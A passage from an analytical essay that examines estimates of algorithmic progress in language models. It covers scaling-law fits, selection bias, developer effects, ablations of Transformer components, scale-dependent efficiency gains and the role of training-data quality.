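This contrast is much less secure than the combined rate. Ho and colleagues refitted the formula many times on random resamples of their models. Whenever the trend for parameters came out high, the trend for data came out low. Neither trend was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, although the combined rate was. Attributing a gain to one term leaves less for the other, and it is hard to tell from the data which attribution is right.

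A small change to the formula can greatly change the split between parameters and data. When Ho and colleagues add a separate effect for the transformer, the trend for parameters becomes −0.048 and the trend for data 0.052. Dividing these by the new exponents implies that each year parameters lose about a third of their usefulness and a given amount of text becomes 18 times as useful. Neither figure is credible as a description of research progress.

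In image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu found the opposite split. Progress made compute more effective but had no discernible effect on how much a model gained from a given number of images. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the image formula has a term for compute where the language formula has one for parameters. Still, forecasters can't reliably use either result to predict whether better algorithms will relieve a shortage of training text.

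### Scale against algorithms

It is hard to say what share of the improvement came from algorithms and what share from scale, because the contribution of each depends on how much of the other is already there. Suppose the reducible loss is 4, and scale and better methods would each halve it. Whichever is added first removes 2, and the other removes 1.

Shapley values, a tool from game theory, deal with this by averaging each factor's contribution over every possible order. In the invented case, scale and methods would each get credit for 1.5. Ho and colleagues apply this averaging to pairs of well-known models. Better use of data accounts for 44 per cent of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 successor, 24 per cent from the 2012 network to GPT-3, and 7 per cent from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3. Parameter efficiency contributes almost nothing, and the rest is scale. Overall,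 they attribute 60 to 95 per cent of the gains to scale and 5 to 40 per cent to algorithms.

Ho and colleagues think the share probably fell because developers started to increase compute much faster, not because algorithmic progress slowed. When they allowed the rate of algorithmic progress to change at the start of 2018, the estimated rate was slightly higher afterwards.

These are shares of the reduction in loss. The algorithmic share is larger if we count orders of magnitude of effective compute instead. The 22,000-fold gain is 4.3 orders of magnitude, and Ho and colleagues estimate that actual compute grew about a million-fold, or 6 orders of magnitude, over the same years. That makes the algorithmic share 42 per cent. The same fitted history therefore gives shares of 7, 24 or 42 per cent, depending on the period and the unit, so a quoted share is ambiguous unless both are stated.

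### Everything that changes with the date

The calendar year stands in for whatever changed over time and does not appear elsewhere in the formula, such as new algorithms and cleaner training text. Ho and colleagues state that their formula cannot separate better data from better use of data.

Testing habits can also change. Papers differ in how they divide text into tokens, how they prepare the test text and how much of it they feed to the model at once. If researchers drifted towards choices that produce lower losses, the drift would appear as progress in the fit. Ho and colleagues added a term for vocabulary size to see how much the division into tokens mattered, and got a halving time of 5.5 months, close to the 6.1 months from their preferred formula. They think the improvements are too large for changes in testing to explain, which seems reasonable for the overall direction but is less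 reassuring about the exact rate.

Context length is a harder case. A model predicts the next word better when it can use more of the preceding text, and developers have made this context much longer. By a rough calculation, the yearly fall in loss from longer contexts could be 10 to 60 per cent as large as the fall the paper attributes to algorithms. It may be right to count much of this as algorithmic progress, since new methods made long contexts practical. Some of it may instead come from uncounted compute, because the usual approximation of 6 × N × D leaves out the extra operations that a longer context requires.

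The loss measures only text prediction, so the time trend excludes some gains that forecasters might assume it includes. These are most gains from post-training and any gains from methods that help a finished model solve problems.

Compute and methods also improved over the same years, which is a problem for the fit as it was for Merali's experiment. The fit can separate their effects only by comparing models that used different amounts of compute around the same date, so it matters why those amounts differed.

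### Better methods and the choice of data

Whitfill makes this last point precise. Developers choose how much data to use, and they may choose differently when their methods are good. To see what follows, he drops the floor and the parameter term and takes logarithms:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year × t − β × ε

An analyst has to fit this equation without ε, the developer's hidden lead or lag. Since ε has no trend over time, omitting it biases the estimates only if it is correlated with ln D.

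Three quantities determine the damage. Let g be the average yearly growth of ln D, V the variance of ln D around that growth path, and c the covariance between ln D and ε. With k = c/V, and with enough models for chance errors to vanish, the estimates are:

fitted β = β × (1 + k)

fitted β_year = β_year − β × g × k

If better developers use more data, k is positive and the fitted β is too large. Because the amount of data also grew over the years, overstating its effect leaves too little of the improvement to be explained by the date, and the fitted β_year is too small.

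The estimated rate of progress is the ratio of the two, so both errors push it down. If r is the true rate, β_year/β, the algebra gives:

fitted rate − r = −(r + g) × k/(1 + k)

Both r and g are positive, and 1 + k is positive as long as more data lowers the loss in the fitted model. The bias therefore has the opposite sign to k, and hence to the covariance.

Whitfill's simulation, in which a true rate of 45 per cent a year was estimated as 16.5 or 93 per cent, follows this equation closely. He kept the actual dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues and generated artificial values of ε, with a thousand runs for each degree of correlation. Setting g to 0.95 and k to 0.25 or −0.25 in the equation gives 17 or 92 per cent. The overestimate is larger than the underestimate because a negative k also shrinks the denominator.

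He does not claim to know the sign of the covariance in reality. It could be positive, because firms with the best data pipelines may also have the best algorithms, or negative, because a firm that already leads thanks to its algorithms has less need of more data.

### The factor of nine

Comparing two estimates of β seems to favour the negative case. The experimental value, about 0.37, comes from training models of different sizes with the same methods, so hidden differences in quality can't distort it. In the first version of their paper, Ho and colleagues found about 0.04. Whitfill notes that, since the rate of progress is β_year divided by β, an exponent nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. Correcting the headline estimate by that factor would change the halving time from eight months to about six years.

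He describes this as a first-pass argument and says the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. His own equations suggest that they must. Adding the two estimates together shows that, whatever k is:

fitted β_year + fitted β × g = β_year + β × g

Each side is the total yearly fall in log loss. Selection can make the fit split this total wrongly between the date and the growth of data, but the fitted total is still correct. With the first version's estimates of 0.036 and 0.04, and g at 0.95 as in the simulation, the total is 0.074 a year. If the true β were 0.37, the growth of data alone would have lowered log loss by 0.35 a year, almost five times as much. The true β_year would then have to be about −0.28, which would mean that methods got worse rapidly throughout the period.

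So selection cannot account for the whole gap, at least in the simplified equation. Part of the gap may arise because the two exponents describe different things. In the experiments, 0.37 applies only to the data term, and the loss also includes a floor and a term for parameters. If the total loss is 3.0 and the data term contributes 0.3, one per cent more data lowers the data term by 0.37 per cent but the total by only 0.037 per cent, close to what an exponent of 0.04 on the whole loss would give.

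Ho and colleagues offer a related explanation. They plotted their fitted curve beside two earlier scaling laws with very different exponents. The curves diverge strongly below about 10^18 or 10^19 FLOP and above 10^22, but have similar slopes in between. About 80 per cent of the models with known compute lie between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, so a large exponent fits the data about as well as a small one. They doubt that the missing floor is the cause, because adding one hardly changed their exponents. That check is not decisive, because the floor is also hard to estimate from their data.

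If they are right, the conversion from loss to compute may be sound within that range even though the exponent looks wrong, because the conversion depends on the local slope. Outside the range it could be badly off, and the largest training runs are now far above 10^22 FLOP. The factor of nine is therefore a poor correction to apply to the eight-month figure. The selection problem also remains, and nobody has measured the covariance that would show the direction of the bias. Whitfill suggests experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or observational data in which a developer's compute changed for reasons unrelated to the quality of its methods.

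### Separating the field, the developer and the model

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, take some of the hidden differences out of the error term by estimating them. Their 809 models date from October 2022 to March 2025. Most come from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts models anyone can download. The measure of capability is MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam. They fit:

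ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model

Here y is the score corrected for guessing, and the left side is its log-odds. The period effect is an improvement common to the whole field. The developer effect is a company's lasting advantage over a group of small developers. The model effect is the remainder, or error term.

The conversion again divides the time effect by the compute effect, which is 0.789. The last period, from July 2024 to March 2025, has a time effect of 0.692 relative to the first, from October 2022 to September 2023. Since 10^(0.692/0.789) is about 7.5, shared progress increased effective compute about 7.5-fold. The midpoints of the two periods are 19.5 months apart, so the increase is about 3.5-fold per year, with a halving time of just under seven months.

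That is close to the rate Ho and colleagues found for earlier models using a different measure, but the agreement is partly coincidence. Mertens and colleagues' estimate of the effect for the middle period, 0.702, is slightly higher than their estimate for the last. On these estimates, shared progress ran at about tenfold a year between the first two periods and then stopped. The data do not show a steady trend, though with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.13, one is still possible.

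The choice of models matters even more. Among the 122 models from ten major developers, shared progress over the same interval is 2.2-fold, which is not statistically distinguishable from no progress. Among the half of those models that used the most compute, it is 51-fold. The compute coefficient is also uncertain, and varying it across its rough 95 per cent interval while holding the period effect fixed gives annual rates of about 2.3 to 11 for the full sample.

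Several developer effects are larger than the shared progress. Microsoft's models perform as well as small developers' models trained with 60 times as much compute, and Nvidia's do about as well. DeepSeek's factor is 2.3. Mertens and colleagues attribute such differences to factors such as good datasets, fine-tuning, engineering and teacher models, which are larger models whose outputs a company uses to train a small one. The teacher models' compute isn't counted, so its benefit is included in the estimate of the company's skill.

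The estimated factors for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are around 10, but the standard errors are nearly as large as the effects. The advantage is therefore least certain for the companies whose progress matters most for forecasts of the frontier.

Developer effects remove part of Whitfill's problem, because a company's lasting quality is no longer part of the error term. They can't remove all of it, because a company may put its best methods into its small models, or its advantage may grow over time. In either case the model effects absorb the difference, and they could still be correlated with compute.

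The model effects are also very large. Models at the 90th percentile convert compute into performance 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, after allowing for developer and period. On a benchmark of difficult mathematics, the ratio is 186. Some of this variation probably has little to do with training efficiency. The leaderboard's 770 entries come from 211 base models, and many are fine-tuned variants of the same one. Where Mertens and colleagues had no separate token count for a variant, they used its base model's count, so two variants can have the same recorded compute but very different scores.

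### Compute's share at the frontier

Mertens and colleagues report that, across their full sample of 809 models, compute explains 32 per cent of the variation in scores, developer effects 14 per cent, shared progress about 7 per cent and model effects 47 per cent. These shares depend on how much each factor varies in the sample. Compute varies 1,321-fold between the 5th and 95th percentiles, but all the models appeared within two and a half years, so shared progress had little time to create differences between them.

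The paper's most prominent claim, that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier, is about individual models. Mertens and colleagues take the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and split each model's fitted score into parts. Compute accounts for 77 per cent of Llama 2 70B's score and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's.

A share of this kind depends on the chosen starting point, because compute's contribution is only defined relative to some smaller amount of compute. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if the starting point is about 10^18 FLOP. If it were 10^22 FLOP, the shares would be about 52 and 81 per cent.

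The change from one model to the other does not depend on a starting point. The log-odds rose by 2.5. More compute contributed 2.9, which alone would have been enough for the whole improvement. Shared progress added 0.7 and the developer effect 0.3, while the model effect subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 did worse than expected for its compute.

Even this comparison depends on an estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, 10^27.6 FLOP, from the website LifeArchitect.ai. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that such figures are very uncertain. If the true figure were a tenth of this estimate and the coefficients stayed the same, compute's contribution would fall to 2.1 and the model effect would shrink to −0.5.

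They repeated the analysis without any of that website's estimates, which makes DeepSeek-V3 the final model. Compute then contributes 1.5. The two scores imply a total rise of about 1.8, but the table lists 2.5 again and its four parts add up to 1.2. Scale still makes the largest contribution, but its exact share is doubtful. The sample also excludes ten reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, because the data do not cover the compute they use while answering. When these models are included, progress at the frontier depends less on scale.

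The results are quite different below the frontier. Google's Flan-UL2 scored 15 per cent with 10^23.1 FLOP, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later reached the same score with 10^21.4, a 50-fold reduction in compute. Shared progress and the difference between the two developers contributed about equally. The fixed-score method would count the whole reduction as progress over time, although a factor of about ten comes from comparing Google's models with Nvidia's. Some of that factor may also be progress, if Nvidia's advantage is recent, but we cannot tell when the advantage arose from an effect that is constant for each developer.

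## Compute growth counted as algorithmic progress

The accounting identity treats compute and efficiency as separate quantities with separate growth rates. This works if a better method saves the same proportion of compute in every training run. But some methods, called scale-dependent improvements, save a larger proportion in larger runs. After a developer adopts one, the measured efficiency gain rises as they train with more compute, even if nobody invents anything new.

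Scaling laws show how large this effect can be. Call the part of the loss above the floor R, and suppose it falls as a power of training compute:

old method: R = K × C^(−a)

new method: R = K′ × C^(−a′)

K and K′ set the height of each curve, and a′ is larger than a, so the new method's curve is steeper. Now hold R fixed. If the new method reaches it with compute C_new, setting the two expressions equal shows that the old method needs C_old ∝ C_new^(a′/a). The efficiency gain G is C_old divided by C_new, so:

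G ∝ C_new^(a′/a − 1)

The same gain grows as C_old^(1 − a/a′) in terms of the old method's compute. If a/a′ is 0.8, increasing the old method's compute by five orders of magnitude multiplies the gain by 10^(5 × 0.2), or 10. The same increase in the new method's compute, which is the compute developers use, multiplies it by about 18. If a and a′ are equal, both powers are zero and the gain is constant.

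An analyst who uses the old method as the baseline will subtract the recorded growth in compute and report the remaining 18-fold gain as algorithmic progress. The saving is real, because the old method would have needed that much more compute. But it came from one invention and many new chips, and it would have stopped growing if developers had stopped adding chips.

### Reverting one invention at a time

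Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models. They started with ablations on a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one component at a time with an older version and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant could reach.

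| Newer component | Older component | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling internal values before each layer | Rescaling them after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | SGD, a simpler rule | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of rescaling | Layer normalisation | 1.09× |
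| Newer schedules for the size of adjustments | Older schedule | under 1.05× |

Each of these gains was less than a factor of 2, and their combined effect was smaller than their product. Gundlach and colleagues built what they call a Retro Transformer, close to the original 2017 design, by reverting four components at once. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern Transformer is 3.55 times as efficient, but they measured a gain of only 1.33 times. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network that dominated language modelling before 2017 and reads text one token at a time. Multiplication predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but they measured a 7.9-fold gain.

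Their explanation is that a model's components are suited to one another. An old component can hurt a modern model more than it hurt the model it was designed for, so ablating each invention separately exaggerates its contribution.

The two comparisons are not independent evidence for this. The LSTM comparison includes the same four components, so the prediction is too high by a factor of about 2.7 in both. That factor also depends on how the gains are estimated. The 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted across models of several sizes. According to a footnote, individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9 instead, so multiplication overestimates the combined gain by only about a third. Multiplying separate gains therefore overstates the total, but it isn't clear by how much.

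Either way, the total is small. Gundlach and colleagues add estimates from other papers for changes they could not easily test, and still get a total gain of less than 100-fold for small models, far short of 22,000-fold.

### LSTMs and Transformers at larger scale

They then tested whether the gains grow with compute. They trained LSTMs and both kinds of Transformer at eight widths on C4, a sample of web text. The Transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 11.2 million. For each design they adjusted the learning rate (which sets how much each training step changes the parameters), subtracted an assumed floor of 1.9 from the loss, and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute.

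The fitted exponent is 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. By the formula above, the gain from switching to a Transformer grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.39, so each tenfold increase in that compute multiplies the gain by 2.4.

The experiments show part of this growth directly. In the paper's first version, the Transformer was 6.28 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3 and 26 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4, which takes more compute to reach. The curves for the modern and Retro Transformers were nearly parallel, and the gap between Adam and SGD also stayed about the same. The steeper slope therefore seems to come from the Transformer itself, with little contribution from later refinements.

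### Dividing compute between parameters and text

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any additional compute on a larger model, with parameters growing roughly as C^0.73 and data as C^0.27, where C is compute. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow at the same rate, as C^0.5. Researchers call this Chinchilla scaling, after the model DeepMind trained to demonstrate it.

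Gundlach and colleagues report that later researchers traced the mistake to three causes: Kaplan and colleagues had worked with small models, left out the embedding parameters (which turn tokens into lists of numbers), and used the same warm-up length for every run.

Correcting the mistake helps more at larger scales, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the parameter and data terms of the loss start out equal, and both have an exponent of 0.37. One developer then follows Kaplan's rule, while another increases parameters and data by the same factor, which is optimal in this case.

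| Growth in compute | Parameters under Kaplan's rule | Data under Kaplan's rule | Efficiency gain from equal growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100× | 29× | 3.5× | 1.5× |
| 10,000× | 830× | 12× | 4.5× |
| 1,000,000× | 24,000× | 42× | 22× |

Under Kaplan's rule, the model soon has far too little text for its size. The data term hardly falls, and adding parameters can't make up for this because the parameter term is already small.

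Gundlach and colleagues made a similar calculation with published scaling laws. They found that the gain shrinks at first, within the range of compute that Kaplan and colleagues had tested, and then grows. It stays below 10 for most of the range from 10^16 to 10^24 FLOP. The recommendation from Kaplan and colleagues was nearly right within the range they tested, but following it wasted more and more compute as developers moved beyond that range.

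### How much of the 22,000 this explains

Gundlach and colleagues extend their fitted curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a frontier training run in 2023, and multiply three efficiency gains to get a total of about 3,360. Switching from an LSTM to a Transformer that follows Kaplan's rule contributes a factor of 352, and correcting the rule contributes 3.7. Improvements that they treat as equally useful at every scale contribute 2.6, mostly from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token.

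On a logarithmic scale, the switch to the Transformer accounts for 72 per cent of that total, the corrected rule for 16 per cent and everything else for 12 per cent. But the first two shares don't come from compute growth alone, since the Transformer was already better at small scale. Without mixture-of-experts, the three factors come to about 1,700. A factor of 7.9 was already present in the small-scale comparison, so a factor of roughly 210 appeared only as compute grew.

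Gundlach and colleagues put the total at 6,930 in their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, and lowered it to 3,360 in the latest revision. The change is in the Transformer factor, which was 725 in the first version.

Dividing 22,000 by 3,360 leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that it may come from better selection of training data, better tokenizers (the programs that divide text into tokens) or many small innovations they did not test. Tokenizers probably cannot explain much of it, because the highest estimate Gundlach and colleagues cite is that an inefficient one raises training costs by 68 per cent. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks even this estimate is misleading, because it seems to describe a tokenizer built for English and then used on several languages.

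The unexplained factor also depends on what counts as a frontier budget. The figure of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP comes from a trend through notable models, but some developers used much more, including Google, whose 2023 model Flan-UL2 took about ten times as much. At that budget, the Transformer's advantage would be 2.4 times larger, and the unexplained factor would fall from 6.5 to about 2.7, before counting any further gain from the corrected rule. A close match with the 22,000 would therefore not be very strong confirmation, especially since the 22,000 is itself so uncertain.

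### The choice of baseline

When the size of an efficiency gain depends on compute, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline method. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but otherwise identical. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by 63 per cent a year. But every model in the series has the same twofold gain over a dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, so the measured rate of progress against that baseline is zero.

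Both rates describe the same models correctly. The LSTM's curve is shallower, so the compute it would need to match each new model grows faster than the compute developers use. In this example, a dense Transformer's curve is parallel to the new models' curve, so the ratio of the compute it would need to the compute developers use stays constant. The formula from the start of the section gives a similar rate for the LSTM baseline, about 75 per cent a year if frontier compute grows 4.2-fold a year.

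Forecasters usually want to know how much better the next methods will be than today's, but an efficiency trend measured from 2012 can rise quickly for years without showing this. Multiplying the trend by further growth in compute makes the problem worse, because part of the trend happened only because compute was growing.

However, the figure of zero progress depends on an assumption that may be wrong. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2026, cites two papers in which the gain from mixture-of-experts grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates conflict, since the larger gain is at the lower compute, but both are well above 2. If either is right, the same series of models would show some progress against a dense Transformer too.

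Raising the gain from mixture-of-experts from a factor of 2 to 7 would also cut the unexplained remainder from 6.5 to about 1.9. Gundlach and colleagues reply in an appendix that researchers found better ways to scale up the number of experts only after the period they study, so it would be wrong to credit the whole difference to models from before 2023.

### How far the curves extend

The largest Transformer in these experiments took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train, by the usual approximation. The 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is almost five orders of magnitude higher. The extrapolation is even longer for the LSTM, which would need 352 times as much compute, or 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, to match a Transformer trained with that budget. That is about eight orders of magnitude more than Gundlach and colleagues used to train their largest LSTM.

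Over such distances, a small error in the LSTM's exponent has a large effect. The table keeps the Transformer's exponent at 0.093 and varies the LSTM's.

| LSTM exponent | Growth in gain per tenfold compute | Growth over five orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 0.064 | 2.8× | 184× |
| 0.067 (fitted) | 2.4× | 87× |
| 0.070 | 2.1× | 44× |
| 0.075 | 1.7× | 16× |

Increasing the exponent by 0.003 halves the result, so the direction is more certain than the size. The gain would stay constant only if the two exponents were equal, and 0.067 is far from 0.093.

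The Transformer's exponent has some outside support. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study with the same tokenizer that found values from 0.092 to 0.106, although Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.154 with a different tokenizer and data. For LSTMs, Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work to compare with, and they acknowledge that better settings might improve how LSTMs scale. Researchers spent years learning to scale up Transformers, but hardly anyone has made the same effort with LSTMs since 2017.

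One check by Gundlach and colleagues shows how much the settings can matter. LSTM researchers normally used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to stop it memorising a small dataset. When they removed dropout, the loss of a small LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. On their fitted LSTM curve, an improvement of that size would otherwise take about eight times as much compute, which equals the entire gap between the LSTM and the modern Transformer in their small-scale comparison. They made the comparison fairer by tuning the learning rate equally for each design, but there may be other helpful settings they did not find. These would bring the curves together only if they helped large LSTMs more than small ones, because a setting that helped equally at every size would just move the whole LSTM curve down.

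The models processed only 128 tokens at a time, which could bias the result in the other direction. A Transformer can connect distant words directly, while an LSTM has to carry information through every step in between, so longer passages might well have widened the gap.

A commenter on Byrnes's post further objected that the ablations leave out methods used in recent models. One was Muon, a newer rule for adjusting parameters, which the commenter thought gave about a twofold gain. Someone from the research team replied that the study covers only 2012 to 2023, the same period as Ho and colleagues' estimate, and that many of these methods came later. That is a fair defence of the attempt to explain the 22,000, but it also means the result doesn't show how much efficiency has improved since 2023.

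### Gains that appear only at scale

In *LLM-e Guess*, a University of Chicago study, Foley, Guo and colleagues (2025) make a related claim in stronger terms. They call an advance compute-dependent if it gives little benefit, or does harm, at low compute and helps a lot at high compute, and compute-independent if it helps about equally at both. Josephson, a co-author, argues in a guest post on the study for Epoch AI's newsletter, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), that compute-dependent advances may account for about 99 per cent of the cumulative gain.

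Most of the evidence for this comes from other people's papers. Foley and colleagues class three innovations as compute-dependent, and estimate gains of 20 to 50 times for the Transformer, 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts and 4.8 to 7 for sparse attention, which lets each token draw on only some of the earlier ones. Their estimates for compute-independent examples are much smaller, at 1.7 times for rotary encoding and 1.67 for layer normalisation.

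Some of these numbers are rough. The lower figure for sparse attention multiplies a twofold saving in parameters by a 2.4-fold saving in time per training step. A model with half as many parameters takes less time per step anyway, so the calculation probably counts part of the saving twice.

In the revised version of the paper, they also tested several methods on models of two sizes:

| Method | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million |
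|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Foley and colleagues read these results as support for their two categories. The two compute-dependent methods improve with size, but only from harmful to roughly neutral, so neither clearly helps at either size tested. The benefits of the supposedly compute-independent methods shrink, and their combined gain falls by almost half when the model roughly doubles in size. If that decline continued, they would contribute little to a large model. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Foley and colleagues also stopped training after 50,000 steps, while a full run of the larger model takes about 600,000, and such a short run would favor methods that mainly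 speed up early learning.

One of the paper's scores also conflicts with the losses reported beside it. Sparse attention scored 0.96 in the larger model, even though it reached a loss of 3.418, compared with 3.542 for the unmodified baseline. By the paper's definition, a method that gets below the baseline's final loss within the same number of steps should score at least 1.

Multi-query attention is an odd test of the theory. Its inventor designed it to make text generation more efficient, and Foley and colleagues report that it made one stage of generation about 12 times faster but left training speed about the same. A training experiment therefore can't show whether that benefit grows with scale.

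In these runs, the combined gain from separate methods was close to the product of their individual gains (3.5 against 3.6 at the smaller size). This differs from Gundlach and colleagues' result, perhaps because they removed components from a finished design, while Foley and colleagues added components to an older one. If so, part of the shortfall in the ablations may come from removing components instead of adding them.

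The two studies also disagree about how large a model must be before the Transformer's advantages appear. Foley and colleagues write that these advantages emerge only in much larger models. Gundlach and colleagues measured a severalfold advantage in models with a few million parameters, so the gain grows with scale but is already present in small models.

Josephson also claims that the most important advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. But by Foley and colleagues' own figures, the two Transformers in the original 2017 paper took 3.3 × 10^18 and 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, and the larger one used less than a five-hundredth of Gundlach and colleagues' budget for 2023. The results were already impressive at that scale. Josephson reports an objection from Tom Davidson, an AI forecasting researcher, that researchers might predict large-scale gains by extrapolating from small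 experiments. He answers that the experiments leading laboratories call small now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, far more than most researchers could have used a few years ago. That may be true, but his evidence mostly shows that the best methods bring larger gains at larger scale. It is much weaker evidence of how much compute researchers need to discover them.

### Progress at constant compute

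Forethought uses the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper to estimate what would have happened with no growth in compute. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency relative to an LSTM rose 21,400-fold along the path that frontier training runs took, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months.

Even the slower rate comes mostly from the single switch from LSTMs to Transformers, without which the doubling time would be much longer. The figure of 155 is also hard to reconcile with the paper's first version, which puts progress at 10^18 FLOP at only 20-fold. But the 20-fold figure is the harder of the two to defend, because Gundlach and colleagues had already measured a 26-fold gap between LSTMs and Transformers in smaller training runs.

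Byrnes goes further and calls the estimate of an eight-month halving time mostly an artefact of the method. He guesses that, apart from the Transformer and the correction to Kaplan's rule, changes to the core learning algorithm have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. He first guessed three to five times, then raised the figure after readers pointed out methods he had missed. He says he has no experience training language models. His figure leaves out better data, post-training and methods that make long contexts practical, so it isn't an estimate of all software progress.

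A commenter doubted that the trend estimate works the way Byrnes describes. Ho and colleagues' data include many models from after 2018, with different amounts of compute at similar dates. If Transformers were improving only because they were getting bigger, a regression should be able to attribute all of the improvement to size and none to the date. This is right in principle, but Ho and colleagues' preferred formula uses the same exponents for older recurrent networks and later Transformers. If those exponents are too small for Transformers, the formula underestimates how much of their improvement came from compute and attributes some of the difference to the date. Fitting separate exponents for each design would show how much this matters.

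Ho, who led the study behind the 22,000-fold estimate, writes in a newsletter for Epoch AI that much of the measured gain might come from scaling up a few changes whose benefits depend on scale.

Byrnes's final check compares two Transformers of similar ability. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for an estimated $43,000. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, has since built a small model called nanochat that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs about $73 to train. Training cost therefore fell 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, which leaves a factor of 100, or about 1.9 per year.

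The switch from LSTMs can't explain any of that, and four later refinements to the Transformer gave only a 1.33-fold gain in the ablations. Byrnes roughly guesses a factor of 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software that uses the chips more fully, and 8 from better data. He did not measure these factors separately, but the training data did change a lot, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to for GPT-2 to a collection of educational web pages for nanochat.

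## Better data counted as algorithmic progress

Byrnes's factor of 8 for better data is a guess, and a standard scaling law can't be used to test it because D, the data term, counts tokens regardless of their quality. If a developer replaces spam with an equal number of tokens from textbooks, the model improves but D stays the same. An analyst who subtracts only the effect of compute then counts the improvement as algorithmic efficiency.

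Better data does reduce the compute needed for training, because training uses about the same number of operations on every token, however much the model learns from it. Suppose half of a dataset is spam and boilerplate from which a model learns nothing useful. A developer who removes that half can train the model on the same useful text with half the compute, which is a twofold efficiency gain with no change to the model or the learning algorithm.

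Removing documents in this way is called filtering, and developers usually do it with simple rules or a small program that scores each page. They also change the mixture of sources, for example by adding code and cutting forum posts. They can target the data more directly by choosing documents that resemble the tasks the model should do well.

### Why loss cannot compare datasets

A model's training loss measures how well it predicts its own dataset, and some text is easier to predict. If the same model is trained on two datasets, a lower loss on one doesn't necessarily mean that dataset is better. For example, a model trained on near-identical product descriptions would have a very low loss but be nearly useless.

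Testing both models on the same unseen text avoids this problem, but it favours whichever dataset is more like the test text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, reduce this bias by averaging the loss over three collections: ordinary web pages, educational pages and text written by a model. Many other researchers compare benchmark scores, which are closer to what people want from a model, although a dataset can resemble a benchmark too.

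The published efficiency trends therefore contain different amounts of data progress. Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time comes from loss on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, and Byrnes argues that better training data improves such a measure only slightly. If he is right, data explains little of the 22,000-fold gain. In an online discussion, a reader applied the same argument to the part of that gain that Gundlach and colleagues could not explain, and a coauthor of their paper replied that they do not claim data explains it. Gundlach and colleagues took their figures for data from other papers.

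The estimates of 6, 10 and 16 times a year come from benchmark scores, so better data could account for much more of them.

### A competition between datasets

A fair comparison of datasets has to keep everything else fixed. In 2024, Li and colleagues set up a competition called DataComp-LM to do this. According to *Hubs or Fringes* (2026), every entrant uses the same pools of raw text, model architectures, token budgets and tests.

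The largest pool holds 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The organisers' selection from it, DCLM-Baseline, keeps only about 2 per cent of the text, by Mohri and colleagues' count. The organisers removed duplicates and obvious junk, then used a small classifier to pick pages that resemble Reddit's simple explanations of difficult subjects or a collection of instructions with answers. *Group-Level Data Selection for Efficient Pretraining* (2025) describes DCLM-Baseline as a stronger starting point than earlier open datasets such as C4 and FineWeb. Many newer selection methods do no better than a random sample of it.

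The organisers chose their example pages by trying candidates and checking the results against benchmarks, so their filter implicitly targeted those benchmarks. A team at Apple did this explicitly in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). Their method ranks web pages by similarity to practice questions from benchmarks and keeps the top tenth. They trained more than 500 models, using up to about 10^22 FLOP each, and fitted scaling laws to the scores.

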